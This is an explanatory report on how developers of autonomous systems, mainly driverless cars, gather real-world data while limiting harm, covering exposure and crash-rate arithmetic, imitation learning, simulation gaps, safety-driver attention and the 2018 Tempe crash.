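# Safety versus deployment in autonomous systems: collecting real-world data while limiting harm

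## Background: learning systems, exposure and risk

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Most current systems learn from large collections of recorded examples, so engineers do not write out every rule of behaviour. Real operation supplies many of those examples and the most convincing evidence about safety, but it also exposes people to harm before anyone knows how much harm to expect. Developers, regulators, insurers and cities all help manage that conflict. They have had the most practice with driverless cars, whose miles, crashes and permits are largely public.

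*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem. Developers can determine how safe a self-driving car is only by running it at scale, but they cannot justify running it at scale while its safety remains so uncertain. Koopman and Wagner want developers to do as much simulation, track testing and supervised road testing as is practicable. These methods all help, but none supplies enough real driving to estimate how often rare, serious events occur.

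Makers of conventional machinery mostly avoid having to deploy a product to learn whether it is safe. According to Koopman and Wagner, traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit is already safe enough for the whole production run and that, apart from recalls, the design won't need to change afterwards. This assumption is hard to defend for software that learns, because a trained network has no design that a person can read and trace tests back to, and a car's software may fail to detect that it has met conditions its makers never planned for. Koopman and Wagner propose an approach called positive trust balance, which accepts a well-supported expectation of safety at launch and relies on field data to strengthen it.

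In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation used 275 million miles without a death as the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless car is at least as safe as the American average. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, while ten thousand would need six weeks. The exposure is 275 million miles in both cases, but the larger fleet leaves much less time to notice a fault and stop.

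### Two uses of the same miles

Operating data has two uses. Engineers use it to improve the system. They look for moments when the software did badly or nearly did, add those moments to the training examples or rewrite the code that handles them, and release a new version. Safety analysts use it to show whether the system is safe enough, by counting harmful events over a known distance and inferring a rate.

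The data that most helps engineers improve an autonomous vehicle is often weak evidence of its safety. A single encounter with a fallen power line may keep an engineering team busy for a month, but it adds only one event to the data an analyst uses to estimate safety. Engineers learn almost nothing from a thousand quiet miles on a wide suburban road, because the software already handles such roads. The analyst can still count those miles, provided the service will spend the same share of its time on such roads.

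Improving a system can even set back the effort to prove it safe. Ten million miles driven with one version of the software provide some evidence about that version. If engineers use those miles to build the next version, it will probably be better, but the evidence comes from a different system. Koopman and Wagner list software changes during a road-test campaign among the threats to its validity, along with favoring easy miles and testing too little in risky conditions. They also doubt that repeating a full-scale collection of road evidence before every periodic update would be practical. Cumulative mileage totals still combine the versions, which is sensible only on the assumption that updates rarely make the system worse.

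Another hazard is contamination, where a system is trained on the data that will be used to validate its safety. Koopman and Wagner call this clearly undesirable and warn that it can happen by accident, when people cut corners or manage data carelessly. A system may perform well on data it was trained on and still be unsafe in new situations.

Collecting more data does not remove the gap between the two uses. Koopman and Wagner imagine a generous programme: 10 billion miles of simulation, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data, and 10 million miles of road testing to check the simulation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 50 kinds of freak road event, each of which occurs on average once in 100 million miles. Each kind has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of being absent from the recorded data, so about 18 of the 50 will be missing. Engineers will not have trained the system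 for those 18, and the simulation will probably not contain them. Together they occur about once every 5.5 million miles, so a fleet that drives 50 million miles in a quarter would meet them roughly nine times. Most might be harmless, but if even one kind is reliably fatal, it alone would cause as many fatal crashes as a target of one per 100 million miles allows.

### Expected harm

The usual arithmetic of risk multiplies three quantities:

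expected harm = exposure × rate of harmful events × average severity

Exposure is the amount of operation during which harm could occur, measured in miles, trips, hours or tasks. The rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Severity is the average harm per event, measured in injuries, deaths, money or another unit the analyst chooses. "Expected" means the long-run statistical average, so the harm in a single quarter can fall below it by chance.

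Suppose a company has 100 cars, each of which drives 50,000 miles a year, and they crash 4 times per million miles. The fleet drives 5 million miles a year, so the expected number of crashes is 20. Over the next few years, the engineers halve the crash rate to 2 per million miles, and the company grows to 1,000 cars. Exposure is now 50 million miles a year, and the expected number of crashes is 100. Crashes have risen fivefold despite the lower crash rate because the fleet drives ten times as many miles. If the average crash is as bad as before, total harm has also risen fivefold.

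A driverless fleet's collisions can be reported as a count or as a rate per mile. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market for driverless taxis, asks readers of its safety data to look at rates, because more miles bring more collisions even while the driving improves. Rates are the right measure for judging the driving, but counts matter to trauma wards and fire chiefs, whose workload depends on the total number of collisions. Neither measure gives the net effect on a city, since some of the fleet's miles replace human driving, which has its own crash rate.

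Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and intends to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). If each car keeps driving as much as it does now, the crash rate will have to fall by 80% to keep the expected number of crashes level.

Collision rates can fall faster than exposure grows, at least for a while. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo's California mileage rose 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while its collisions fell from 291 to 201. This is weak evidence about injuries because it covers only one quarterly change and counts any contact, however slight. The size of the improvement also depends on the unit of exposure. Rides fell 3% that quarter because July and August were weak, while the share of miles with no rider aboard rose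 from 41.1% to 47.9%. Collisions therefore dropped by about 41% per mile but only 29% per ride. An empty car has no passenger to injure, but it exposes nearby cyclists to the same risk as an occupied one.

A careful analyst calculates exposure × rate × severity separately for each set of conditions and adds the results, because a fleet's crash rate on quiet streets by day differs from its rate on wet freeways at night, where higher speed also makes each crash worse. A company that enters new conditions therefore cannot assume that its old average still applies. The three factors are also not equally well known before launch. A company chooses its exposure and can estimate severity fairly well from ordinary crash records, but it does not know the rate, and the direct way to measure the rate is to accumulate exposure. This is the circular problem again, and it is also the argument for keeping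 exposure small while the rate is uncertain.

### Who is driving

Whether a crash rate reflects the software's performance depends on what the human was doing. The standard vocabulary for describing the human's role comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document from an engineers' association. It divides driving automation into six levels, according to which parts of the driving task the person and the system each perform.

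| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback after a failure or at the system's limits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | n/a |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
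| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead while the driver steers, is driver assistance. Supervised automation, Level 2, handles both steering and speed, but the person must watch the road and correct mistakes immediately. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over when prompted. Fully driverless operation begins at Level 4, where the system also handles its own failures, for instance by leaving the traffic lanes and stopping. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it acts only for a moment. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, sorts trips by whether the person has to drive throughout, only when prompted, or not at all.

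SAE International's levels of driving automation describe features rather than whole cars, and the manufacturer assigns them. Each level defines what the driver and the system are supposed to do, which an observer cannot work out from watching the car. For example, someone who neglects the road with cruise control on is still the driver under this scheme. Because the levels only define these roles, a high level is not evidence of safety.

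The manufacturer also sets the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, including road types, places, speeds, weather and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A crash rate from inside a domain is poor evidence about driving outside it. Regulators can narrow the domain a manufacturer has chosen. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several entered a section closed for construction (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

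A safety driver watches an automated vehicle under test and takes over when needed. Results from miles driven with a safety driver reflect the combined performance of the person and the software. Driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles, are driven with no human driver, either in the car or remote.

People still help driverless cars remotely. In remote assistance, a car that cannot get past an unexpected construction site, for example, sends a request, an employee draws a path around the obstruction, and the car's own system follows the path. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time, which SAE International does not count as automation. Remote assistance is routine. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance by Waymo cars in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The rate was the same as in the previous quarter, so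 demand for remote help grew with mileage, including miles driven without passengers.

### Who decides

The developer first chooses the operating conditions and judges when the software is ready, and it holds most of the data. In the United States, companies must also report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, while states issue permits. California's rules are among the most detailed. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system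 is acceptably safe for its stated use. Afterwards, the DMV can restrict the fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it operates in.

Fifty thousand miles is a very small sample. At Waymo's recent California rate of six collisions per million miles, a company would expect 0.3 collisions over that distance. Most companies with that rate would therefore finish the phase without a collision, and so would many with a worse one. The requirement can expose gross faults but can't establish a crash rate, so the judgment of whether a system is safe has to rest mostly on the safety case.

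A second state body, the California Public Utilities Commission, approves passenger service, and in August 2026 it allowed Waymo to expand into Sacramento and San Diego. Cities have less authority, though under the new rules local emergency officials can declare a no-go zone, and companies must direct their cars out of it within two minutes. Insurers set the price of liability, but they have little evidence for judging a newcomer. Koopman and Wagner point out that a short driving test suffices for people because examiners know how human judgement matures and because insurance is compulsory, but no test alone can measure the equivalent maturity in a machine.

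### The scale of driverless service in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 American cities in November 2026. Its rider-only mileage rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March that year to 271.3 million at the end of June. That total is close to Kalra's 275 million, but it spans years of software changes, and Kalra's test did not rest on mileage alone. In September, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions an interim goal of 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

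Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. On 3 September 2026, the company announced that its robotaxis had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but did not make clear whether that figure included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Without that breakdown, nobody can use the figure to calculate a driverless crash rate.

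Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026, some of them only for testing. *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026), a news report on Baidu's quarterly results, gives the service's distance as about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter and more than 390 million (about 240 million miles) in total by 31 October. This total is not directly comparable with Waymo's because the report does not separate driverless distance from other autonomous driving.

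## Why real operation is needed, and what can be learned without it

Most driving software that learns begins by imitation. Engineers record people driving and train a network to output what the person did at each moment. Researchers call the result a policy, meaning a rule that turns what the car senses into steering and speed. Collecting recordings from ordinary drivers exposes nobody to unfinished software, but the recordings are not enough to finish it. The software gets into situations the human drivers never reached, and the worst hazards are so rare that even enormous collections of recordings miss many of them.

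### Compounding error

A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain very little about getting back from the edge. When a policy trained on them makes a small mistake, it drifts toward the edge, where the view resembles few of its training examples. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

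In 2010 Ross and Bagnell showed that a policy imitating an expert driver has an expected cost over a whole drive at most εT² higher than the expert's. Here ε is the average probability, over the situations the expert meets, that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's, T is the number of steps in the drive, and each step costs at most 1.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000 (100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the policy has about a 10% chance of making a mistake during the run. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the policy never recovers from the first one, a run with a mistake loses about 500 steps on average, so the expected loss is roughly 50 steps. If all the risk is at the start, a 10% chance of losing all 1,000 steps gives an expected loss of 100, which equals εT².

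*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a policy on the expert's recordings and let it drive. The expert then marks the right action for every situation the policy reached. The engineers add these examples to the old ones, retrain and repeat.

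The bound on the extra cost becomes roughly uεT, where ε is the error rate in situations the policy reaches itself and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the same numbers and u = 1, the bound is 0.1 instead of 100. If the expert needs two seconds to correct the mistake, u can be 20 and the bound 2. If nobody can undo the mistake, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before, so it is weakest for the mistakes that matter most to safety.

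Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game with a track that floats in space. Training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and hardly ever showed a recovery. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

The εT² analysis treats each action as right or wrong, but a steering angle is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that settles by itself after a push. An error that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. These are worst cases. Expert data with enough variety avoids the problem, and committing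 to several actions at a time greatly reduced it in the paper's simulations.

Current driving models can still plan well from recorded data but often fail when they drive in simulation. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. In the open-loop test, a model planned a few seconds of driving from one recorded moment, and a program scored the plan. In the closed-loop test, the model drove in simulation, so its actions determined what it saw next. Four models produced successful plans for 86–95% of turns in the open-loop test. The same models completed 9–68% of turns in the closed-loop test, even though it used a more lenient rule.

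The team measured the drift itself for one model, called garage. When garage planned from points on the human driver's path through a junction, its intended position two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around that path in 2–3% of frames. When it planned from wherever its own driving had taken it, this rose to 12%. The car's direction mattered much more than its position. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm at the junction entry had almost no effect, but rotating it by 4 degrees toward its weaker side made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

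Gao and colleagues then applied DAgger to an open-source lane-keeping model that was not designed for such turns. Training on driving logs raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and closed-loop training raised it further to 76%. The driving logs therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. Leaving out the examples from situations the model itself had got into lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the simulator.

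Collecting such corrections requires letting an unfinished policy drive. In a simulator this harms nobody, but the corrections are only as good as the simulator. On the road the policy's mistakes can hurt people, so a safety driver is there to catch them.

### Rare hazards

DAgger can't correct a policy for a hazard that the policy has not met yet. A simple model shows how slowly driving uncovers such hazards. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard that the software can't handle. A car meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average, and engineers fix the software for each kind the first time a car meets it. At the start, the fleet meets an unhandled hazard every 100,000 miles on average. After the fleet has driven n million miles, the probability that a given kind has not turned up is e^(−n/100), and the expected rate of unhandled hazards is the starting rate multiplied by that probability.

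| Miles driven | Kinds not yet met | Miles per unhandled hazard | The same, with uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 905 | 110,000 | 147,000 |
| 100 million | 368 | 270,000 | 221,000 |
| 500 million | 7 | 15 million | 330,000 |

Ten million miles would be a large test programme, but it would barely change the rate of unhandled hazards. To reach one unhandled hazard per 15 million miles, the fleet has to encounter 993 hazards that it can't handle. If one in a hundred of those encounters injures somebody, about ten injuries will occur before the fleet reaches that rate.

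The model assumes that hazards are equally common and arrive independently, that someone notices each one, that the fix is immediate and perfect and creates no new fault, and that the roads never change. Some of these assumptions matter little. For example, if a fix works only nine times in ten, and engineers notice the failures, the rate after 500 million miles is still one per 9 million miles. A delay in fixing hazards matters more, especially for a big fleet.

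The assumption that does most to make the result look good is that every kind of hazard is equally frequent. The last column of the table keeps the same starting rate but splits it between 50 kinds of hazard that each occur once per 10 million miles and 5,000 kinds that each occur once per billion. Progress is faster at first, because the common kinds turn up early, but after 500 million miles the fleet still meets an unhandled hazard every 330,000 miles. Koopman and Wagner warn of this pattern, which they call a heavy tail. If hazards follow it, a developer may not be able to afford to find enough of the unknown ones for high confidence, even if the software handles every known one.

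Some of these miles can be driven by humans, without exposing anyone to the software. Human drivers also encounter hazards such as fallen power lines, so recordings of their driving help to uncover them. But those recordings won't include hazards that the software causes, such as a motorist swerving around a driverless car that has stopped for no visible reason.

### How performance scales with data

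Developers can't count the hazards they haven't found, so they measure how error falls as they collect more recordings. Many studies find something close to a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction. Often the error eventually levels off above zero.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based model at the chipmaker NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured error as the distance between the position the model predicted three seconds ahead and the position the human driver reached. Beyond the largest dataset, they estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. Their fitted curve levels off only 6 or 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so more data of the same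 kind could not improve this model much. Part of that limit comes from the network, since a larger one reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. The estimates are probably also too low, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted 4,793 hours for an accuracy that took 8,192.

In closed-loop simulation, the gains stopped far sooner. The distance the car covered before leaving the road rose with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about 1 km. The tests used two highway scenarios with little traffic, so the car mostly had to stay in its lane.

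Waymo's researchers got a more encouraging result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of manual driving by the company's safety drivers. In closed-loop simulation, the number of failed scenarios kept falling as a power law as they used more computing for training. They found that the best use of ten times the computing was to make the model about four times as large and train it on a little under three times as many examples. A failure was a collision the policy caused, or much more or much less progress than the human driver had made. Because the count includes hesitation as well as dangerous driving, it cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

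The two studies may disagree for several reasons. Waymo's model receives the positions of road users and the layout of the road, whereas NVIDIA's has to interpret rendered camera images that differ from real ones. Waymo also enlarged its model along with the data. But Naumann and colleagues tried varying the training images and enlarging the planning part of the network, and neither change improved on the plateau. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that imitation in a simplified simulator, without camera images, also levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

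In robotics, the amount of extra training data needed to improve reliability depends heavily on how precise the task is. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to put a peg in a hole. By their fitted curves, halving the failure rate takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations when the clearance is 10 mm, but about 38 times as many when it is 4 mm. A better camera arrangement or a better demonstrator made finer precision possible, which more demonstrations alone could not do.

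The kind of data can matter more than the amount. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, taught a real two-armed robot to fold clothes. Its success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160. In a separate experiment, the team started with a policy that succeeded 58% of the time and had people take over whenever it failed. Three rounds of training on those corrections raised the success rate to 93%. The two experiments began from different policies, so their results can't be compared directly hour for hour. They fit the theory, though, because the remaining failures came from situations that the demonstrators never got into.

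### Human-driven logs

Companies can record human driving wherever people drive, without exposing anyone to the software. The recordings show what roads look like, what other road users do and how competent drivers respond. Most of the recorded driving is routine. In the dataset that Naumann and colleagues used, 91.8% of the material was lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes.

Careful selection gets more out of the same recordings. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, sorted clips into groups, such as by city, and ran small training trials to estimate how quickly the benefit of adding clips from each group would shrink. They then added clips one at a time from whichever group was expected to give the largest gain. The method matched the performance of training on the full pool while using 42% fewer clips.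 The team tested its models on the same open-loop benchmark on which the models in Gao and colleagues' study turned well, so the saving may not carry over to a car that drives itself.

Selecting from existing recordings can't supply events they lack, most obviously near-collisions. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that near-collisions were scarce in a driving model's training data but frequent when the model drove in simulation. Training on the model's own drives cut the share of extremely close encounters by 45%.

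### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software runs in a car that a person is driving. It receives live sensor data and plans what it would do, but does not control the car. A program compares each plan with what the driver did and saves the moments when they differ sharply, along with other events such as hard braking.

Shadow mode can gather data on a large scale. If 100,000 customers' cars each cover 10,000 miles a year, together they drive a billion miles. Under the equal-frequency model above, they would meet practically all 1,000 kinds of hazard within the year. Engineers can also run a new version of the software while a human drives, before letting it steer. This tests it on today's roads, with real sensors and on the computer that will run it.

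A fleet can meet a hazard without detecting it, though. If the software fails to detect a child at the roadside and the driver passes safely without braking, the two agree, so the program saves nothing. When they disagree, either the driver or the software may be right. If they differed sharply once every 20 miles, the fleet would produce 50 million clips a year, and engineers would need other software to select the ones a person should see.

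The largest gap in shadow mode is that the software's choices have no effect. If it would have braked for a shadow, the car carries on, and nobody learns whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. The software then plans again from wherever the human has driven the car, so its errors never accumulate. Measurements of the garage model suggest how much this could hide. The model strayed in 2–3% of frames inside junctions when it planned from the human's positions, as in shadow mode, and in 12% when it drove itself.

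### Closed courses

On a closed course, the real car is tested in staged events, such as a dummy crossing from behind a parked van or a vehicle cutting in at a set speed. Staff can repeat each event, change one thing at a time and measure exactly where everything was. The public is not at risk, although the staff may be.

These tests suit requirements with a definite pass mark. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) gives the example of a minimum following distance in a United Nations vehicle regulation. The same regulation has a far broader rule that the system must cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Staged events alone cannot show that a system meets this rule, because someone must first show that they cover what the car will meet on the road.

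A course also reveals physical faults that software tests tend to miss, including slow brakes, delayed signals and sensors that misread a wet surface. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies in six countries. One described models that behaved differently after engineers compressed and converted them to run on the car's own computer. Another described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and would not recur under the same conditions. A few runs through a staged event could easily miss such a failure.

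Time limits the number of tests. A crew that stages 40 encounters a day needs five working weeks to complete 1,000. Designers can also stage only the encounters they have thought of, and a dummy on rails does not reproduce a pedestrian who hesitates, waves the car through or changes their mind.

### Replayed logs

In replay, a simulator restores a recorded scene at a given moment, and the new software drives from there while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Engineers can test each new version overnight on every difficult event in the archive. This is a good way to check that an update has not brought back an old fault.

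Replay becomes unreliable when the new software acts differently from the original driver. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind does not react and may drive straight into it. If it arrives at a crossing two seconds late, the pedestrian it was supposed to yield to has gone. Both results are artefacts of the replay. The reverse problem occurs when a recorded drive is replayed in a changed scene. In one simulator that Gao and colleagues used, the replayed human drive scored 0.88 out of 1 in scenarios without extra vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them. The score was lower because the recorded drive could not adjust to the extra vehicles, some of which the simulator steered toward the car.

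Waymo's researchers therefore mixed recorded road users with simulated ones that respond. In each 30-second scenario, the policy generates 128 possible continuations, chooses one, follows it for a tenth of a second, then repeats the process. But the simulated road users also learn by imitation, and *Flow-ERD* (2026) points out that a learned traffic simulator works from its own previous outputs, so it too drifts into situations its data doesn't cover. By the end of a long simulated encounter, the traffic may behave unlike any real traffic.

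### Simulation

A full simulator generates everything, including the images the car's cameras would see. Engineers can build the scenes by hand, as in a video game, or reconstruct them from real recordings so that the simulated car can leave the path the recorded car took. They can also train a world model, a network that generates the next moments of a scene from the previous ones and, in some versions, from the car's actions.

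World models are improving quickly. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes one with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Results from much smaller models predicted its error to within 3.6%. Repeated passes over the same video were about as useful as new footage, so a lack of footage was not yet limiting the model. But that finding applies to predicting typical video. A model trained on recordings has little basis for predicting events that the recordings lack, and it may generate a skid that looks plausible but has the physics wrong.

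Xiaomi has used a world model to train a driving policy in closed loop. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that after this training, the policy had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios in simulation.

#### Accelerated testing

Simulation is also well suited to accelerated testing, in which engineers make dangerous events far more common than they are on the road and then adjust the crash rate to match real driving. Suppose a sharp cut-in happens once per 100,000 miles. Engineers start 10,000 simulated runs at the moment of a cut-in, and the software crashes in 200 of them, or 2%. Its crash rate from cut-ins is then one per 5 million miles. If the engineers simulated ordinary driving instead, they would need a billion mostly uneventful miles to see 200 such crashes. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe adding up expected harm in this way across every scenario in the system's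 operational design domain.

The shortcut reduces only random error, which with 200 crashes is about ±14% at 95% confidence. If sharp cut-ins are three times as common as the engineers believed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the mistake. The estimate also leaves out the risk from any hazard missing from the list. A practitioner told Song and colleagues that a program that searches for dangerous scenarios can also produce ones that would never happen. A car trained on those may brake for hazards that aren't there.

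#### The gap between simulator and road

The best test of a simulator is to drive the same software through the same situations on a road and compare the results. Several recent studies have not done this. Naumann and colleagues left out real-car tests because of the engineering effort they require. *LEAD* (2025), which describes a policy trained in simulation, lists demonstrating closed-loop benefits in the real world as future work.

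Comparisons between simulators give an indirect idea of how poorly simulated results might carry over to the road. One model in Gao and colleagues' tests passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. For five of the models, the developers had trained the model or reported results in one of the three simulators. These models passed an average of 64% of turns in that simulator and 36% in the other two. The simulators contain different turns, so some of the spread may reflect difficulty. But replayed human drives passed 88–100% of turns in all three, which suggests that much of the spread comes from how each simulator looks and behaves. A developer who had tested a model in only one simulator could have been badly wrong about its performance in the others, and has no obvious reason to expect it to do better on the road.

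The human replays also allow a rough check of the simulators against reality. People had driven those turns on real roads, yet one simulator recorded 11% of the drives as leaving the road. A few drivers may have clipped the kerb. If not, the simulator's map or its placement of the car is slightly wrong, and a failure rate of a few per cent for software tested in it would mean very little.

How much the gap between simulation and reality matters depends on what is being tested. The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed trust simulation more for planning and control than for perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor quirks are hard to reproduce. A simulator with crude graphics may be adequate for testing whether a car leaves enough room when it merges, provided the simulated drivers behave realistically, but it is useless for testing whether the cameras will pick out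 a grey trailer against a grey sky. Engineers have to check each use of a simulator against physical tests, and checking how other people behave around the car requires driving on public roads.

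## Testing in public with a human ready to take over

Simulators and closed courses leave gaps that a developer can fill only by letting the software drive among the public, with a safety driver ready to take over. Unlike shadow mode, this shows what follows from the software's own decisions. It also makes the public's safety depend on how many of the software's mistakes the safety driver catches:

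rate of uncaught errors = rate of serious errors × share the supervisor misses

Suppose the software makes one serious error per 10,000 miles and the supervisor catches 99% of them, so one error per million miles gets through. Engineers then improve the software to one serious error per 100,000 miles, but the supervisor, who now rarely has anything to do, catches only 90%. The public is no safer per mile, because one error per million miles still gets through. If the company then doubles its test fleet, the public is exposed to more of these errors in total.

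Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a test programme's safety case has to cover both the software's expected errors and how well people will catch them. They consider testing most dangerous when the software fails too rarely to keep a supervisor alert but too often to be safe without one. The figures below are invented to illustrate how that could happen.

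| Miles per serious error | Share caught | Miles per uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 95% | 600,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1 million |
| 1 million | 70% | 3.3 million |
| 10 million | 50% | 20 million |

Koopman and Osyk recommend tightening supervision as the software improves, at least until the software alone is almost as safe as an ordinary driver.

Even at the error rate at the start of this table, a supervisor who covers 150 miles a shift would see a serious error only about once every 67 shifts. After the tenfold improvement, that falls to once every 667 shifts, or once in nearly three years of full-time work. Minor mistakes will happen more often, but they also become less common as the software improves.

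*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay on why test cars have safety drivers, concedes that testing puts the public at risk and asks how much risk is tolerable. It compares using safety drivers to letting teenagers drive under adult supervision. The comparison is only partly fair, because a parent beside a learner expects mistakes every few minutes, more often than a safety driver does.

### How attention fails

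People are more likely to miss an event when it is rare, even if it is obvious. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which people watched road clips a third of a second long and judged whether a hazard required immediate action. When 4% of the clips contained a hazard instead of 50%, people missed even the most dangerous quarter of the hazards at least twice as often. Telling participants about the effect beforehand did not reduce it. A supervisor in a mature test car has longer to look, but serious errors by the car are far rarer than hazards were in the 4% condition.

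Attention also declines over time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people monitoring a simulated automated car for hazards detected 30% fewer at the end of the drive than at the beginning. In another simulator study, described in Rice Magazine, accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over 40 minutes. It was at best about 88% in the first ten minutes, so people made mistakes from the start. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) attributes such declines partly to underload, in which a task demands so little that the mind wanders.

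Looking at the road may not be enough either. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of reliable supervised automation, the car ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. All 21 trusted the system highly. They apparently saw the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it.

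None of these experiments gives a catch rate to use in the formula. Most used ordinary drivers, and simulated hazards arrive much more often than real ones. Still, the experiments make it hard to assume a 99% catch rate without evidence.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's sensor records and footage from a camera facing the driver.

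| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, then expects her to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
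| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected the woman in time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers.

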